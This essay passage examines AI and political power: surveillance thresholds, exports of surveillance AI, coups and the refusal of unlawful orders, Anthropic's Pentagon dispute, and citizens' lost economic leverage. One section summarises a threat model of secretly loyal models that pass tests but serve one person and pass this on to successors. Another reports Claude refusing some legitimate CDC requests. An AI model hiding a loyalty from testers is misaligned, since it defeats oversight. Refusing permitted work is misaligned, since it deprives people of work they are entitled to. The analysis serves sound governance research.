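The figures do not apply directly to 2026, because they cover facial recognition in one country and end before language models were in wide use. Language models let a government analyse what people write as well as where they go, which could make the effect larger. China already had cameras, identity records and a capable police force, so the same software might achieve less in a weaker state. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

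### The calibration dilemma

Facial recognition works best when the police already have a picture of someone and need to identify them. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had staged a one-man protest. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his privacy, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court.

It is much harder to find future organisers among people who have not yet done anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers therefore face what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police go after many innocent people and create new enemies, but if it is high, they miss real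 opponents.

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose that 1,000 of a city's 1,000,000 people are organising against the government. The police can set their detector in two ways:

| Setting | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% of the rest | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
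| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |

The loose setting wrongly flags only 2 per cent of people who are not organisers, but organisers are so rare that about 21 of every 22 people it flags are innocent. The strict setting cuts the false alarms by 95 per cent but leaves 400 organisers free.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the police do with them. Putting 19,980 extra names on a watch list costs little and might go unnoticed. Arresting that many innocent people would anger their families and colleagues. It would also weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to obey if obeying does not keep them safe.

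Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and suddenly loosens again. Their main example is China's Health Code, the pandemic system that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could confine people to their homes, often without an explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and in December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

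The example fits the theory only loosely. The Health Code was designed to find infections, not dissidents. The red codes in Henan were not prediction errors, because officials knew whom they wanted to stop. People also had many reasons besides false alarms to hate the lockdowns. The backlash forced the government to change a policy but did not threaten its rule for long, and the government later punished some of the protesters.

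### Whether better AI removes the dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI cannot make repression cheaper and more effective, and their first reason is that dissent is rare. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people to find ten real threats and wrongly flags thousands. They conclude that this problem would remain however much processing power the system had, because real threats are so rare.

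The arithmetic is fixed, but the error rates that go into it are not:

share of flags that are correct = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of people who are organisers (0.001 in the illustration), c is the share of organisers that the detector catches, and f is the share of everybody else that it wrongly flags. If a better detector still caught 95 per cent of organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of other people, it would correctly flag 950 people and wrongly flag about 100. Some organisers would still escape and some innocent people would still suffer, but the police would find it much easier to decide whom to act against.

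A government could also use a language model to recheck the 20,930 people flagged by the loose setting, who are too many for most police forces to investigate by hand. The model could read everything on file about each of them. If this second check had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, about 900 organisers and 400 innocent people would still be flagged. In practice the mistakes would often be related. For example, a journalist who interviews organisers, or an organiser's sister, would probably look suspicious both times.

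The other two reasons that Anastasopoulos and Lian give are harder to overcome with computing power. One is that people adapt. They wear masks, use coded language and leave their phones at home, so a model trained on earlier dissidents relies on signals that current ones have learned to avoid. But organisers who give up their phones reach fewer people, so surveillance can weaken a movement even when it fails to identify anyone.

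Political incentives also distort the data. Local officials judged on stability have reason to hide incidents, and to invent threats when Beijing demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems exaggerate how well they work. A better model trained on this material would give the leadership the same false picture, stated more confidently. China's algorithm registry gives Beijing some information about companies' systems, but not about what a county official left out of a report.

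Better AI would therefore reduce the dilemma without removing it. The reduction could be large where the government is looking for a few organisers. It would be much smaller when a whole population turns against the government at once, because dissent is then no longer rare and the government cannot arrest a million people even if it identifies them all correctly.

Surveillance can also deter people who overestimate it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is looking. People who think the cameras capture everything censor themselves, which costs the government nothing. But they also hide their grievances, so the rulers may not know how unpopular they are until the bluff fails. As surveillance systems improve, their actual abilities get closer to what these people believe they are.

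### Whether governments that buy surveillance AI last longer

Governments in many countries have bought these tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which sellers from 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. China's sales of these tools leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies far more than its sales of other advanced technology did, while American sales showed no such tilt.

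Autocracies and weak democracies tended to import Chinese surveillance AI when unrest rose. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, such a country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import it. Mature democracies did not respond this way. The pattern may become harder to track, because trade data won't record a government hiring one consultant with a language model, as Mali's did.

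Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, sees the power to suppress any protest as the main danger of AI in authoritarian states. The trade study supports a weaker claim. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

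Even if the gap is real, it could have more than one explanation. Elections also became less fair in the countries that imported more during unrest, and Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may have led to both the imports and the decline. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. Rulers who were also buying weapons and rigging elections might have stayed in power without the cameras.

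More recent figures have the same problem. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) compare digital repression scores across the world. The mean score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. They write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the rise, because it lets security forces sift far more information at lower cost.

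That may be right, but the scores don't isolate AI's contribution. They cover surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation together, and a government can shut down the internet without AI. Between 2021 and 2025 Myanmar's army seized power and Russia invaded Ukraine, and both governments would have tightened control of the internet even without new software. The number of countries above the mean is also a poor measure of change. If the mean is recalculated each year, the number can rise while repression falls everywhere. A better test would compare similar countries that adopted surveillance AI at different times and check whether repression rose after each adoption.

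Opponents of governments use digital tools too. In Hungary, they used them to expose official corruption and communicate outside the state-controlled media. Feldstein and Joshi believe this helped voters remove Viktor Orbán in 2026, after 16 years in power. In Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, young protesters organised through smartphones and social media and forced their leaders out, even though Bangladesh shut down the internet and Nepal banned the main social media platforms. Nepal's ban helped set off the protests there.

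These cases show that digital repression can fail, but they provide little evidence about AI. The protesters relied mostly on phones and social media, which were already common when Chinese police were buying facial recognition systems. None of the three governments had surveillance on China's scale, and Hungary and Nepal held elections that the opposition could win. People also remember successful movements better than those the police broke up early. AI could help opponents search leaked documents or reach people in more languages, but Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that governments have far more money and computing power.

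Iran is a harder test because its government had both the tools and the will to use them. After the 2022 protests, it installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, surveillance could not prevent the uprising and did not end it. The government survived because its forces and foreign militias used live ammunition, and they may have killed more than 30,000 people.

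## Whether AI lets leaders rule without officials and soldiers

Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot. Cameras can identify a protester, but people still have to make the arrest, guard the prison and fire the guns. Rulers have always depended on such people, who can refuse an order, delay it or leak it. If AI did their work and always obeyed, a leader who wanted to break the law would need far fewer accomplices.

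### The power to refuse

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, and soldiers and police went to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, so Yoon had to keep the number voting to end it below 151.

Yoon's orders failed at several levels. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not comply. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians, and he soon told legislators about it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Many ordinary soldiers moved slowly. About two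 and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Martial law failed partly because people refused orders, but also because crowds got in the soldiers' way, television showed the events live, and the constitution gave the Assembly a quick way to act. Some people did obey. Police shut the gates, and soldiers broke into the building.

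One officer's refusal may not stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. A military court jailed him, and his army went in under other officers. China's leaders had about two weeks to replace him. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had only hours to replace those who resisted his martial law order in December 2024. Refusal works best when the leader cannot find a substitute in time, and AI could provide substitutes very quickly.

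### What automation would change

People who seize power today need many others to help them or at least to stand aside, as Tom Davidson explains in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, argue that AI could replace enough of those people for a small group to succeed, even in an established democracy.

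The most direct way for a leader to rule without officials and soldiers is to replace them with AI systems that obey only the head of the institution. A president might acquire such systems lawfully and for good reasons, and later give them an unlawful order.

The systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive, or a spy with access to the training process, might produce a model that behaves normally in tests but serves that person at critical moments. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

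A small group might instead get the most capable models before anyone else. It would then have the equivalent of a large expert staff for planning and persuasion, without recruiting people who might report the group.

Copies of one model are more alike than people are. Suppose an unlawful order can be carried out only if ten commanders obey it, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8^10). Ten copies of one model would tend to respond in the same way, so the chance that all ten obey could be close to 80 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, so 11 per cent is too low, but they still differ more than copies do.

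The main weakness of the argument that AI could let leaders rule without officials and soldiers is how much automation it assumes. No army can yet hold a capital with machines alone, and machines need people to supply and repair them. Automating its forces would take a government years, and legislators and generals would see it happening. But the government wouldn't have to replace everyone. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly hesitated to force their way in. He might have needed only a few hundred machines to do it instead.

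AI could also strengthen the check. Nobody can threaten a model with prison or the loss of a pension, so a model trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than an officer who fears those punishments. The effect of automation therefore depends on how developers design the systems and who can change them.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each route. They recommend that developers and governments adopt explicit rules against AI helping with a coup, that independent teams test whether models follow those rules, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable models, and no small group of officials to control enough military AI to seize power.

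### Ordinary systems in democracies

AI already influences whom officials stop, investigate or attack, though democracies have not given it control of their armies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, chosen because they clearly use AI for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, operate under different kinds of government, and have enough public documentation in English.

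| System | Place | Use | A feature that enables abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits find little |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects | Operators largely decide what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
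| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly checked a target for only 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Monitoring Uyghurs | It combines medical, utility, location and other data |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments | Police used it to detain protesters |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use. Similar features that enable abuse kept appearing in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. These included merged databases, gaps in the law and human checks that staff skipped. The researchers had expected the features to differ greatly between the two types of government.

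Lavender shows that human review can be a weak check. According to investigative reports, the analysts mainly confirmed that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They could have refused its recommendations, but a 20-second review gave them little basis for doing so. The Xinjiang platform shows that the software does not need to be advanced. It collects information with sophisticated cameras but uses simple rules to determine whom the police detain.

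The systems differed more in what happened after someone found a fault. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after bias audits, and officials had test results showing that it did worse than the existing process. Only SlimmeCheck and the British vans had outside evaluators. Russia's biometric data law exempts the security services, and China has not published results from the Xinjiang platform's trials.

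This comparison cannot show how often democracies misuse AI, because the researchers chose kinds of system that already worried them. They left the study of features that prevent abuse for later work. They also treated systems as comparable even though a wrongly flagged benefit claim is far less serious than mass detention. Their evidence does support the narrower conclusion that elections alone do not keep the tools of repression out of a democracy.

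### Tools that a later government inherits

Amsterdam's audits worked because the city's leaders were willing to act on them. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) asks what happens when a government that wants to abuse its power inherits such checks.

An agency that uses a language model needs to show that its decisions follow the law, so it adds fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records, and a review that either passes or flags each proposed action. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass and actions that are flagged the "alignment surface". A new government can find this boundary by submitting an action and revising it until it passes. In an older agency, leaders who wanted to use a regulator against their opponents would have had to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and any of them might have leaked the plan.

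The core of the model is a calculation about repeated attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p × q)^(m × n)

Here p is the chance that one attempt both passes review and could do serious damage, and q is the chance that the action then lasts long enough to matter. The government can make m attempts at each of n decision points. Suppose p is 2 per cent, q is 50 per cent, and the government gets five attempts at each of 20 decision points. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63 per cent. If AI spreads to 60 decision points, that chance rises to 95 per cent. With 20 decision points, if courts act faster and cut q to 10 per cent, it falls from 63 to 18 per cent.

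More standardised procedures can therefore help at first and do harm later. They make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also make it easier to learn what will pass. These figures illustrate the pattern:

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Moderate | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Heavy | 15% | 25% | 36% |

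Peterson does not recommend keeping fewer records, because records can reduce the risk by helping outside overseers. Criteria that insiders can learn and reuse increase the risk, and reforms often bring both. The risk can also outlast its cause, as when a government automates quickly during a budget crisis and its successors find the system too expensive to dismantle fully.

The result comes from a mathematical model without data and depends on the model's assumptions. Clear rules can also shrink the grey area in which abuse looks legal, and Peterson accepts that if they shrink it fast enough, the danger from standardisation could disappear. Researchers could test the model by checking whether contested decisions pass review more often after a change of government in agencies with more automated procedures.

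### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also refuse to allow some uses of it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows both the value and the danger of such refusals. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic prohibited these uses because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

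The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, and said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

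In a four-page memo setting out the government's case, Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Claude a "black box" and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a military operation. Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, the company had said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions.

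On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused a law meant for sabotage by adversaries. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The court also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract, and other agencies were soon working with the company on its Mythos model. But the court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

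The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that decision go to a different court, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority saw weighing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to the legal blog Notice & Comment.

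Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had said which threats it meant. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

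Hegseth's objection to "unelected" executives deserves to be taken seriously, because voters choose the president but not who runs Anthropic. If the army came to depend on one company's model, that company could shape military policy for reasons the public never learned. Its next owner might use that power to favour a party or a foreign government. The company could also drop its restrictions whenever it needed money.

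Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a product that didn't suit it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. That argument is good as long as other suppliers exist. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because where the law is old or unclear, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what it allows, and people under secret surveillance have little chance to challenge those decisions.

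Anthropic's veto was weak. The restrictions existed only in a contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic was therefore much easier to replace than Yoon's commanders. If every supplier insisted on the same restrictions, they would have real force, but a few executives would be deciding military policy. Congress could avoid both problems by deciding whether the armed forces may use AI for autonomous killing or mass domestic surveillance.

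### Which safeguards would work

A law still needs a way to stop officials who break it. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of an action officials can submit for review, and separating the people who evaluate it from those who carry it out. An agency might have to send one finished proposal to an independent reviewer instead of testing fifty drafts against the software. In the example above, cutting the attempts at each decision point from five to one lowers the chance of success from 63 per cent to 18. But the limit also gives honest officials less feedback and slows their work. A president who can dismiss the reviewer at will can soon undo the separation.

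Courts and legislatures also need to reverse bad decisions quickly. South Korea's Assembly ended martial law in one night. In the American case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the challenge, citing an active military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, and that deadline passed about three weeks before the court ruled. A later victory could restore the contracts but not the lost time. When AI helps choose whom to detain or kill, even a quick ruling may come too late, so those uses need approval beforehand.

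AI systems that refuse unlawful orders come closest to replacing what the Korean officers did. They would work best in flagrant cases, such as an order to stop a legislature from meeting. Many orders are harder to judge, and a cautious model will sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. An army would not accept such refusals in combat. A government that controls a model's training could also remove the refusals, or switch to a model without them. A law requiring the refusals would therefore need outside inspectors to test the version in use.

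Inspectors, legislators and judges need their own access to the models and records. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer its Claude Gov models to all three branches. When Trump issued his order six months later, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts, which the president could not cancel through an executive agency.

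Access to records would also help against the repeated attempts in Peterson's model. A hundred rejected versions of one order would be good evidence that officials were looking for a loophole, but someone outside the executive would have to be able to read them. Military records would often have to stay secret. Congress's intelligence committees already review secret programmes without making them public, but members of the president's own party may be reluctant to investigate.

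## Whether citizens lose power when their work is not needed

Soldiers and officials can refuse an order because a leader needs them to carry it out. Most citizens have a weaker version of the same power: governments need them to work and pay taxes, and employers need them to turn up. If AI did their jobs, they might lose this influence even if nobody staged a coup or broke a law. The argument has four premises:

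1. States and companies invest in people, and listen to them, largely because they need their work and taxes.
2. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work better than people, would end that need.
3. Whoever controls the AI would then gain little by educating people, paying them or heeding them.
4. Citizens would have no other way to make them do so.

People who make the argument often leave the fourth premise unstated, although most of the disagreement is about it. The second premise is also uncertain because economists' forecasts of the labour share vary widely, but the argument could hold even if people kept some jobs.

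### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

In essays published in 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up worse governed. Drago and Laine think powerful people care about everyone else because ordinary people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because it collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated, but one that lives on taxes from AI companies lacks that reason.

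Some jobs may survive because customers want a human being. Drago and Laine give the example of teachers, whom most parents would probably prefer to a machine. But they argue that someone still has to pay the teachers, and a state that no longer profits from educated citizens has less reason to do so. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent from oil.

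Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people, which limits how badly they can treat people. A state that starves its population, for example, loses its workers and soldiers. They think we underrate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on its people.

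Some researchers argue that citizens would lose power if AI made their work unnecessary. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. People could also lose influence over culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they were gone.

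The two accounts differ over who ends up in charge. In the intelligence curse, a small group of people controls the AI and stops investing in everybody else. In gradual disempowerment, even that group may lose control without anyone intending it. For example, a chief executive who insists on human managers loses business to rivals who let AI decide, and a general who insists on human officers falls behind a faster enemy.

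They also differ over remedies. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues warn that one obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and pay everyone an income, could backfire because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

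*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or a political revolt, and either could cut off the money and electricity that AI development needs. Citizens' loss of influence might then stop halfway, or become sudden and violent.

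### A bargaining example

To judge whether people could lose power because nobody needs their work, it helps to know how they gained it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich elite governing nineteenth-century Britain gave the poor the vote because they could threaten revolution. The elite could have offered money instead, but the poor had good reason to expect the payments to stop once the danger passed. The vote made the promise of redistribution believable, because a poor majority could then set taxes itself.

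Britain gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Income inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927.

A simpler example, with a strike in place of a revolution, shows how automation could change this bargain. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and sharing power would cost the elite 20 a year in higher taxes. If workers produce 60 of the 100, a year-long general strike would cost the elite 60, so it does better to share power. If machines produce 95 and workers only 5, the strike would cost the elite 5, so it does better to refuse.

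The elite abandons the bargain when the workers' contribution falls below 20. That contribution could therefore fall from 60 to 25 without ending the bargain, and one more modest fall would end it. If real politics worked like this, citizens might get little warning before they lose the bargain.

The example leaves out at least three things: the cost of repression, the possibility of revolt, and votes that people have already won. The first two can reverse the result:

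| Situation | Cost to the elite of refusing | Cost of sharing power | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers produce 60 and can strike | 60 | 20 | Share |
| Workers produce 5 and can strike | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Workers produce 60, but the elite can break any strike for 10 | 10 | 20 | Refuse |
| Workers produce 5, but a revolt has a one in four chance of taking all 100 | 25 | 20 | Share |

When repression is inexpensive, workers can lose bargaining power even while the economy still needs them. The surveillance tools that Chinese police already buy could therefore weaken workers' position before mass automation does.

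People do not need jobs to revolt. Automation might even give rebels more to gain, because they would not need the old workforce to run the factories and data centres they seized. Whether they could seize these sites would depend on who guarded them and whether the guards were people or machines.

Acemoglu and Robinson also find that the elite can avoid giving the poor the vote if the poor can threaten revolution often, because the poor can then trust the elite to keep paying them. If serious threats are rare, only a permanent concession will satisfy the poor. Surveillance that made unrest rarer could therefore force the elite into a bigger concession when unrest did come, unless it ended unrest altogether, in which case the elite would not have to concede anything.

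People in democracies already have the vote, so the elite would have to take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite can't, on the ground that excluding people is costly once political parties exist. Their later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drops this assumption and lets the elite mount a coup. A coup is more tempting in an unequal country, because democracy redistributes more from the rich there. Suppose a coup would cost the elite 30 and democracy costs them 20, so they accept democracy. If automation moves most income to owners and voters respond with taxes that cost the owners 40, a coup becomes cheaper for them than democracy.

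Political rights have not always depended on how much damage a group could do. Acemoglu and Robinson think the threat of revolution was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to poorer people. But they think changes in elites' values, competition between factions for new supporters, and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women.

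### How AI could break egalitarian institutions

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho builds on this history to describe how public schools, pensions, unemployment insurance and eventually democracy could collapse. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and freedom.

He argues that owners of capital have always needed other people's labour and skills, so they have had an interest in a healthy and educated population. Earlier machines replaced muscle, and displaced workers could move to jobs that needed more thought. AI replaces the thinking, so displaced workers may have no jobs to move to. It also makes revolt less likely, through surveillance and virtual worlds absorbing enough to keep people from caring about politics. The rich would then have no material reason to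 pay for public services, or for the universal basic income that people often propose for a world without work.

Carvalho doubts that conscience would protect citizens whose work is not needed, because the rich could live almost entirely apart from them. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and he owed them protection in return. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, spends the profits on food and household help, and pays tax at each step. If it switched the factory to making robots that farm its land and clean its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

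If AI became cheap, anyone with enough capital could do the same without a monopoly on it. People might also make themselves easier to replace. A student who reads that AI beats 85 per cent of competitive programmers has less reason to learn to code, so the next generation of programmers is less skilled and companies automate sooner.

The factory story is hard to believe in full. One family could not make its own computer chips, medicines and spare parts, and a government could tax the land and the robots instead of the sales. Carvalho also tends to treat the elite as a group with a single interest. The rich back different parties and compete with each other, which gives some of them a reason to seek the public's support. He accepts this when he discusses remedies, saying that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions.

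### What oil did to democracy

No country runs without workers, but some governments already get most of their money from a resource that takes few workers to produce, such as oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Because of their resource income, they depend little on taxing their citizens.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. He found at least limited support for each of three explanations. The first is that governments use oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so fewer people demand a say in government. The second is that they spend it on their security forces. The third is that oil-driven growth brings fewer of the social changes that usually help democracy develop.

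Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2007) instead compared individual countries before and after they became resource producers. They also matched producers with similar countries that had little or no oil, such as Venezuela with Colombia. They found that dependence on oil or minerals made no difference to how democratic a country was. The published version (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), which used data going back to 1800, also found no evidence that resource dependence made countries less democratic.

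Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when only countries that produced at least $500 worth per person were counted as oil producers.

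Andersen and Ross's explanation is that a few foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms and the money began to reach the rulers. Evidence from countries whose oil production has declined fits this account. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their production peaked. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries and to their own earlier trends.

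The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much weaker. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil's clearest political effect is to keep dictatorships in place. Findings for democracies conflict, partly because few democracies are rich in oil. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, find that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus*, which covers developing countries from 1935 to 2014, finds a curse only if the analysis ignores the institutions that countries already had.

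Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. When it found oil in 1969, it had been independent since 1905, women had voted in its national elections since 1913, and it had an honest civil service and working courts. It put much of the oil money into a public wealth fund. Good institutions may not be a precondition, since Timor-Leste built a democracy while depending heavily on oil, without Norway's advantages.

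Oil-rich dictatorships also differ widely from each other in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt, and Oman's rulers had faced a long rebellion. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear.

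### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

In some ways AI could weaken citizens more than oil wealth does. An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and engineers, but AI could do those jobs too. The rulers of an oil state also know that the oil will run out one day, whereas AI keeps improving.

Norway's experience suggests that a strong democracy can survive a large oil windfall. It does not show whether a democracy would survive if it no longer needed its citizens' work, because Norway gets about 30 per cent of its public revenue from oil and its people still work and pay taxes.

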